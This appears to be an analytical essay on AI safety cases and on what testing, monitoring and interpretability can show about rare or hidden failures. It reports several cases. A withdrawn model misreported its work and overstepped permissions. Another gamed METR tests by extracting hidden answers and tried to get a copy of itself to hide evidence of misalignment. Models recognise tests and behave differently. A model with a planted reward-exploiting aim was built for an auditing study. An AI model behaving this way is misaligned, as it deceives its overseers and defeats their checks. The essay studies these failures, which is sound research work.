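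Part of OpenAI's answer is that it does not rely on alignment alone. It monitors most deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools, and evaluates how easily a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Monitoring lets the company keep some control in the later stages, as long as its models continue to write down what they intend to do.

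### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

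In this case, internal tests stopped a product the company wanted to sell, which critics often suspect never happens. But OpenAI gave up fairly little, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hopes to reuse the same base model for further training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had no recent model to sell and a rival was ahead.

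Jain also compares the model with its predecessor, which is a weak standard. A model can be no worse than the last one and still be unsafe, especially if it is more capable or has more access. The tests might also have missed the kind of model Cohen worries about, which behaves well only during tests.

### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

People in established industries have long complained that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. A developer that has spent a great deal on a model wants to use it, and the people who write the case may look for evidence that it is safe instead of asking how it could fail. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason badly. He thinks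 developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

One reply is that a developer has the same motives whether or not it writes a safety case. If an executive approves a model after an informal discussion, outsiders cannot see what she assumed. A written argument gives them specific claims to challenge, which Buhl and colleagues think is one of its main benefits. This seems right if the readers include people who want to find mistakes. Otherwise, a long document with a diagram may make a weak argument look stronger. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

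OpenAI's written dissent is a sensible attempt to supply such a reader, but it depends on colleagues feeling free to disagree. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. OpenAI replied that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but employees who believe open disagreement is risky may write milder dissents even if the company never meant to discourage them.

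Outside readers could help with this. OpenAI describes the assessors it admitted in November as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). In the September guidelines, OpenAI also says that auditors should have enough access to check whether a safety case is valid. thezvi would like board members and technical staff to have a veto as well, so that the power to stop a run does not lie with one level of management.

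### What other industries include

Feakins and colleagues object instead that safety cases for AI leave out much of what engineers elsewhere mean by the term. In other industries, work on a safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers identify hazards early and change the design to reduce them. Writers on AI have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and they answer by testing it for dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because they passed a test.

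An AI developer that followed the older practice might change the training data so that a model never learns much about chemical weapons. It might also decide, before building a new kind of model, whether better performance justifies reasoning that is harder for people to read. These choices are expensive to make once the model is finished and a designer has to approve it.

They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without the argument that should explain why the evidence is enough. A failed attempt to make a model write an attack does not by itself show that the model cannot write one, since the testers may have lacked skill or time.

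Feakins and colleagues conclude that AI developers should reform safety cases rather than drop them. They accept that AI needs some new techniques, but they do not think its novelty excuses developers from using the old ones. Developers who use the name "safety case" without the methods can no longer appeal to the success of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

Developers could reply that they have to rely more on testing than engineers do, because they cannot calculate a frontier model's behaviour in advance as engineers can an engine's. This explains why their safety cases are weaker but does not strengthen them. On the view that limited evidence permits limited use, a developer with a weaker case should allow less use.

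OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the complaint about timing, because they require a case before and during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also asks staff to repair faulty training tasks that would reward a model for cheating, which changes how the company builds the model as well as how it tests it. But the guidelines do not cover pre-training. Feakins and colleagues would probably also object to separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

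thezvi thinks the guidelines would put OpenAI miles ahead of its current practice if it fully carried them out, but that even then they would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He is worried about relying on a list of risks. The coding assistant has the same problem in the last row of its table, since two careful teams can both overlook a way for it to do harm. He would also count an attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if the safeguards stop it, which seems sensible, because an attempt is evidence about the model's trustworthiness whether or not it succeeds.

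### When limited use is still too much

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, objects to a basic part of the view, that developers can sort out problems as they appear. According to The News International's summary of his argument, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, this approach will fail once AI agents act autonomously. He wants AI laboratories to resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, with enough overlapping protections that a human error does not lead to disaster.

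OpenAI can answer that it now has overlapping protections, and that its limited trial let it catch the long-running model's faults before more people had access. The trial also shows that pausing a model does not undo what it has done. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already used its method in their own entries. The spread of a good training method is a minor concern, but if the model had posted a password or a working cyberattack, closing the page would have helped little.

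Limited use is only as safe as the worst thing the model could do during it. The developer has to show in advance that it can contain or reverse this, so the evidence cannot come from the trial itself. For an agent that could break out of any sandbox and keep control of what it took, no use might be limited enough to be safe. A developer who applied the view consistently would then refuse to run the agent at all, as Cohen recommends. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

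OpenAI has moved partway towards this view. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it went far beyond what they can understand. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each capability threshold, and the industry could raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques grew. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which it has found harder as they become more capable.

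The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits, and capability is hard to measure. OpenAI would start with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and combine it with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without moving closer to a threshold based on perplexity alone. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

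## What testing can show about rare or hidden failures

Nearly everyone in this debate wants developers to test their models, but they disagree about what a developer can conclude when a model passes. Cohen thinks developers can learn little about a sufficiently capable agent from its good behaviour in tests, while supporters of limited use would accept a good record as grounds for somewhat wider use. Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic that applies to any system, even one with no aims.

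### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a model fails on an unknown fraction p of its tasks. Testers give it n independently chosen tasks and it never fails. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A clean run would be surprising if p were large, so the testers can rule out large values. By convention, they rule out any p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

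(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Testers who always calculate the limit this way will set it below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, that supports a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 such trials support a rate below 0.1%. To support a rate below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails once.

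A developer that can run thousands of copies of a model at once can easily test it on three million short questions. Three million agent tasks of eight hours each would take one copy about 2,700 years, or 10,000 copies about 100 days. Even after passing every task, a model that customers give five million tasks a day could still fail five times a day. Testing alone cannot support some claims in practice. The example safety case from Buhl and colleagues puts the yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. To support that figure, the developer would need about 30 million years of testing without such an event.

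The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of customers' tasks are long sessions with many software tools, and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those and never elsewhere. If the testers leave out long sessions, they can run three million trials without a failure and report a failure rate below one in a million, when the real rate is one in 100,000, ten times higher. The trials must also be independent. Testers who reword 100 questions 30,000 times each learn much less than they would from three million independent trials. Finally, if the people or programs that grade the answers miss half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

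### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the problem of testing for rare failures in aircraft and nuclear plants long before it arose in AI, and two papers published in 1993 showed how severe it is. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

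Developers can try to save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why further testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and fixing them helps less. In one command and control system, testers had to run the software nearly 12 times as long to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer. Data from other large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years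 of running.

If an observer starts with no useful prior belief about the failure rate, and the software has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100 is 91%, of another 1,000 is 50%, and of another 10,000 is only 9%. A failure-free run of any length therefore gives even odds of another as long. A developer who has watched a model for three months without seeing it fail has little reason, from that alone, to trust it for ten years.

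Someone with good reasons to trust the software before testing can be more confident. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the software has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, a person must have more or less believed this before the test began. A good record with earlier products does not justify such a strong belief. By their formula, if a company's methods have worked on all of its last n products, the chance that they work on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five products. This assumes that the next product is like the others, which a more capable model may not be.

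Experts' calculations are not a safe substitute either. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses are often wrong when they are meant to show that accidents are improbable enough. He does not attribute these errors to wickedness.

These results apply only to failures that must almost never happen. If a company uses a model to draft invoices and can tolerate one mistake in 1,000, a few thousand representative tests can show that the model meets that standard.

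### What is worse for AI

Conditions change faster for a frontier model than for a flight computer, because customers keep connecting models to new tools and giving them new kinds of work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Developers also keep changing the models. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Strictly, a developer that retrains its model to remove a fault should restart its count of failure-free trials.

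People also search for faults in AI models on purpose. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a billion. Three million random tests would have about a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. An attacker who finds one can use it every time and post it online, so it may then appear far more often than once in a billion prompts. Developers employ people to look for such prompts by attacking the model themselves, but these attacks are not a random sample, so the 3/n formula does not apply. If skilled attackers find nothing in a month, the developer has learned that any remaining fault is hard for similarly skilled people to find in that time.

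The third difference is that a model may behave better when it is being tested, whereas a flight computer does not. If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, only a tenth of the trials provide evidence of how it behaves unobserved. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its unobserved failure rate is then 30/n instead of 3/n. If it recognises every test, additional trials provide no evidence of its unobserved behaviour.

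### Whether models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier evidence of it. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These figures include only what a model writes down. Models that do not reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still notice them.

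Li and colleagues therefore asked twelve models directly about 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models read each record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need or to be measuring the model's performance. A record scored higher when more of the answers pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A model that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

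The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues used a similar method in 2025 and found scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on agent tasks. The two studies used different records, so the difference between their scores does not measure progress.

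Scores like these also depend on which questions researchers ask. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by as much as 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. The model that had taken part in the real conversations also mattered, as every judging model rated Claude's conversations as less like tests than other models'.

The study measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked, and the main concern is a model that hides its awareness.

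When six of the models judged real coding sessions, about half of their answers wrongly called the sessions tests. The questions may have suggested that answer, but a model that made this mistake as often in practice would behave as well during much of its real work as it does in tests. A model that rarely made the mistake would be a greater concern for developers, and newer models are better at distinguishing tests from real use.

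Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals a model produces when it recognises a test, and its behaviour on safety tests changed. Testing can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, since a model may also behave worse in a simulation because it recognises that nothing there has real consequences.

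In a related experiment that Krywko describes, Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the model's answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer and more critical, though the average effects were small. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, so anyone relying on written reasoning would have missed the recognition. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are observing it. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, replied that sampling real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right, because records of real use avoid much of the recognition problem, but a developer can collect them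 only by running the model.

### Eleven hours or 270

Testers sometimes cannot settle on a single score for a model. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

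The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon then depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
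|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the test can measure reliably |

None of the three rules is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show whether a model could do the task properly, and finding a hidden answer takes some skill. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

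It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but the trend is a weak basis for it, because the most important models for a safety test to catch are those that depart from the trend.

In OpenAI's records of incidents inside the company, METR found cases where the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected this fairly overt misbehaviour and disclosed it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

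The essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* illustrates this worry with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. If developers change a model's training and then find fewer cases of deception, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it.

METR could accept some results as good news, even though many faults are bad and few faults may be worse. The meaning of an incident count depends on how good the monitoring is, and developers can test the monitoring separately. If it reliably catches misbehaviour that researchers have planted, a fall in real incidents is better evidence of improvement. METR's reassurance is open to a different objection. A company that catches clumsy misbehaviour has not shown that it can catch a model that hides its actions well, because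 such a model would leave a different record, or none.

METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. It also warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says it changed none at OpenAI's request.

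### Whether tests can rule out hidden aims

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing cannot verify some claims at all. By behavioural assurance they mean evidence from what a model does, including when testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They think such evidence is often enough to support claims about bias or to show that a model has a particular ability. But they say it cannot show that a model has no hidden aims, because a model that hides its aims during every test produces the same test results as a model that has none.

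This argument is correct about a model that hides perfectly, but much weaker for one that sometimes slips. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its model has hidden aims at 10%, and that a model with hidden aims would reveal them in one test in 1,000. Such a model would get through 3,000 tests undetected only about 5% of the time. Passing all 3,000 would therefore not verify that the model has no hidden aims, but it would lower the chance that it has them to about 0.6%.

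The calculation therefore depends on how well real models hide, and the developer does not know the figure of one in 1,000 that it needs. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which suggests that current models do not hide very well. Transluce's finding that newer models no longer reveal whom they have recognised suggests that this could change. Selecting models that pass tests will also tend to remove those that hide badly and leave those that hide best, which are the most dangerous. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right that a regulator should not accept passed tests as proof, but a developer that cannot verify a system may still be able to provide evidence about it.

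Better tests can catch only models that misbehave at some point during testing. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published tests of training meant to stop models from scheming. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this work showed better access helps testers draw out bad behaviour, but they argue that a model that suppressed its aims throughout testing would still show none.

Seth and Sankarapu also claim that laws already require more than testers can supply. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents with the access that independent evaluators usually get, and concluded that none is limited to claims that outsiders can check. Singapore's voluntary testing scheme came closest, because it mostly concerns properties such as bias and robustness. This survey is less convincing than the logical argument, since they checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary texts.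 As they acknowledge, many of the documents also call for companies to follow a process and report on it, not to prove that a model has no hidden aims.

### Looking inside as well

Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a concept, such as deception, from a network's activity patterns. In a 2025 study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

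Rare failures are a problem even for a probe that does well in tests. Suppose a model gives a million responses and ten are deceptive. A probe trained to detect deception might catch nine or ten of them, but if it also wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, it would flag about 10,000 of those. Roughly one flag in 1,000 would be real, and the developer would need another way to tell which. The probe also learns from examples of deception that researchers already have, and a hidden aim may not produce the same pattern as those examples.

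Seth and Sankarapu would therefore combine a probe with two other checks. In one, researchers disable or replace activity in part of the network to see whether it causes the behaviour in question. In the other, they compare the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three checks on secure computers and publish the results even if the checks failed. The probes could run today on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set of checks is not yet practical for models with more than 400 billion.

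The proposed trial covers claims of the form "the model reliably does this in these circumstances", such as refusing to help make biological weapons. To check such a claim, a verifier needs test cases with known right answers, and nobody has these for an aim they have not yet found. The trial could therefore make evidence about refusals much stronger and still leave a regulator unable to say that a model has no hidden aims.

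Researchers also disagree about how mature the methods are. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders, a once-promising way of breaking a network's activity into understandable parts, did worse than simple probes, and one in which the autoencoders failed to beat random baselines. They admit that their proposal might replace weak evidence from tests with weak evidence from internals that only looks more scientific. A developer could also train a model to produce the internal pattern that a probe expects. In support of the methods, they cite an experiment in which teams with access to a model's internals were better at finding an aim that researchers had planted.

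### Whether weak evidence adds up

A developer could reply that no single method needs to be conclusive. Tests, incident records and studies of a model's internals have different weaknesses, so each can catch failures the others miss. A model that recognises a test may still visibly misbehave during a month of ordinary work, and a probe might detect deception that people reading the model's answers would miss. METR recommends a version of this approach, in which analysts examine a developer's internal incidents and consider whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

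The reply is sound in principle, and some evidence supports it in practice. METR learned things about GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI's incident records that it could not have learned from a time-horizon estimate. Li and colleagues want developers to report how recognisable each safety test is alongside its results. Readers would then at least know which results to discount.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that came from a company with a good record and then passed a long test without failing. They concluded that the two pieces of evidence together should make an observer more confident than either would alone, but not dramatically more.

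Butler and Finelli warn more specifically about methods that fail together. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write three versions of a program, use the majority output, and assume that two versions will rarely be wrong at once. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were unrelated, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system to be over 300 times safer than it was. In an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance.

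Tests, monitoring and probes differ from one another more than three programs written from one specification do, but they could still share a cause of failure. A model that knows how developers look for misalignment might behave well both in tests and under monitoring. Training the model until all three methods detect nothing wrong may remove the fault or only the signs of it. Combining methods works better when the developer keeps at least one of them out of training. METR credits OpenAI with keeping checks on its model's written reasoning out of training, so that the model has less reason to conceal its intentions there.

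Littlewood and Strigini also suggest not using software where it must almost never fail. Under British guidance for nuclear plants at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. A plant that had to be safer than that needed separate safety mechanisms as well. A developer could likewise assume that a frontier model's failure rate is no lower than tests can support, and rely on other safeguards for any further safety required. But a frontier model might look for a way around those safeguards, a risk that nuclear engineers did not face with faulty software.

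## Whether a checker can catch faults in what it could not have built

The model's designer and the biologist who ran the tests on biological weapons could not have done each other's work. Dividing the work like this makes sense only if people can find faults in things they could not have made themselves, and they often can. For example, most people who notice that their roof leaks could not have built it. But they may not notice that the beams are too thin until the first heavy snow.

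### Why checking might be easier

The clearest examples come from mathematics. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Computer scientists use the name NP for the large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most believe that many of these problems cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

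Paul Christiano thinks that in almost every field of research and engineering, checking work is easier than producing it. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea she would never have had. Physicists can confirm that general relativity fits the observations much more easily than they could have invented it, and a customer can find out whether a chip works by running programs on it. He thinks software is also easier to check than to write, at least if the reviewer can run the program, get clear explanations from the programmer and see good tests. He was answering Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could check the most consequential plans an AI system might propose, including plans for alignment research.

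Christiano adds that judging a machine-learning result usually takes more data than the paper contains. Experience with peer review supports him. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice gave the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Many of these reviewers could have written similar papers, but they had little time, and the conference does not ask them to verify every line. The results are therefore better evidence about hurried checking than about checking in general.

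Checking can also be much easier than building and still be too hard to do reliably. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 ways to make models honest, of which ten work. A reviewer who could not have devised any of them accepts nine of the ten good ones and only 5% of the bad ones. That 5% is about 50 methods, so only about 15% of the methods she approves work. To raise that share to 90%, she would have to accept only one bad method in 1,000.

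The calculation becomes less favorable if checking gets harder as the proposals become more complicated. One reader raised this with Christiano and suggested that a lot then depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress is slow, people may get useful help from systems whose plans they can still check, but if it is fast, they may lose the ability to check and not notice until later.

### The client who cannot judge the expert

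*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) makes the best-known argument on the other side. It starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects developers who hand alignment research to AI to be in the client's position.

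A client like this doesn't know what to ask for. He also can't tell a real expert from a confident fool or someone willing to hide problems, so he may well hire the wrong one. With AI, the equivalent of hiring is training. If people who are poor judges of alignment research reward a model for research that looks good to them, they will train it to produce research that looks good to them whether or not it is good. Worse, they will not notice the problem, so they cannot fix it by trial and error.

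In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed. Researchers look inside the model and find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. They correctly report that it is not trying to deceive anyone, and their manager decides to trust the answer, but nobody notices that the model never assessed the action. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot this particular mistake, but he thinks real mistakes will be subtler.

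Wentworth has a similar reply to Christiano's examples. A customer can see whether a program runs, but may not know to ask whether another programmer could understand it or change it later. Wentworth thinks that in many fields, knowing which questions to ask is most of the skill, and anyone who knows them is already close to being an expert. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that this disagreement accounts for most of the others between them. A reader objected that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who thinks it is hard to tell whether somebody is good at their job.

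A reviewer of Wentworth's original post makes the strongest reply. If checking ideas were no easier than having them, someone who had solved alignment could not convince the relevant people any better than someone with a wrong answer. Science would hardly work either, yet it does work. This seems right, but science is often slow. Expert mathematicians took eleven years to find the flaw in Kempe's proof, and the designer may have to decide within weeks. The reviewer agrees with Wentworth that careless laboratories could ask their own AI for a plan and then go ahead with a reckless one. The reviewer has more hope for a laboratory that takes one small step at a time, thinks hard about each proposal, and has strong guardrails against deception, though nobody yet knows how to build those guardrails.

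Wentworth recommends that the client learn more. He expects partial knowledge to help, since a manager who had thought about ways alignment could fail besides deception would be more likely to question that answer. The designer can learn more about some of the claims she has to judge, but probably not all.

### What makes work checkable

Christiano and Wentworth can both be right about their own examples. In most cases, a checker's ability to catch faults seems to depend on whether the work comes with evidence she can use and whether its maker is trying to mislead her.

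Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is not prime by multiplying 89 by 97. A sceptic who is told that a 600-digit number is prime needs a proof, because the digits alone don't show it. Likewise, a tester can show that a model will explain how to make a poison by sharing the prompt that worked, but has nothing comparable to share as evidence that no prompt will work.

Some results in a single release can be much easier to check than others. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many, but not all, came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. For a theorem with a machine-checked proof, a reader only has to make sure that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. For the rest, mathematicians have to work through the argument themselves, although the model's success with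 the checked theorems gives them some reason for optimism.

A maker who wants to help can also choose to build something easy to check. Suppose the designer's company hires a contractor to write part of an app. An honest contractor can keep the code short, explain each part and write tests for it. A contractor who wants to leave a backdoor can make the code long and confusing, and needs to get only one weakness past the reviewer. Some of Christiano's critics therefore think that in areas such as fraud and espionage, checking could be harder than doing the work oneself.

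Christiano answers that people rarely have to check alone. Someone could design a chip that only looks useful, but he thinks this is harder than designing a useful one. If someone else explains why the chip is useless, he expects customers to be able to follow the explanation, even if they could never have found the fault themselves. A critic who wants to expose the fault can therefore undo some of the maker's advantage, if the critic is skilled enough to find it.

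A maker's honesty is not enough when the work itself does not show whether it is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets aside sabotage by AI agents and cases where researchers know they have failed. It argues that automated research could still go wrong because much of alignment consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The results could look compelling to people and to other AI systems but contain the same critical errors throughout. Even though nobody had lied to the developer, it would then be confident in a system it had failed to align.

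### A model with a planted aim

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) tested whether people can find an aim that somebody else has put into a model. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as people would but makes some systematic errors. The researchers taught a language model about several of these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had only read about. In effect, its aim was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not this helped the person asking.

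Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim. Between them, they searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and studied the network's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the aim.

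This is encouraging because the successful teams worked out what was wrong with a model they had not made. However, they were skilled researchers who might have been able to make it, so the experiment is weaker evidence about checkers who could not. They also knew they were looking for something. And because the researchers who built the model planted the aim with written documents, the training data contained strong clues to it. An aim picked up by accident during reinforcement learning might not leave such clear clues. The difference in access probably explains much of the fourth team's failure, but only one team was in that position, so luck or skill could also have contributed.

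### Research with a score, and without one

Two studies from the summer of 2026 show how well AI agents do research that is easy to check and research that isn't. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied research that a computer could score. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

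The scores rose for all ten faults. On a separate test that the agents never saw, the best methods also did better than no training, and they still worked on larger models. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to come up with a method. On all seven faults the people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, and the people closed 20%.

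Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But a developer that wants better methods may not care whether the contest was fair. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing charges, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed human researchers on another scored problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

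Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were small, so a method could usually lower a score by about 11 points without failing. All ten winning methods passed, although all ten made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check ruled out a collapse, as the researchers say, but did not establish that the model's abilities were unchanged. Another version of the paper, more modestly and accurately titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

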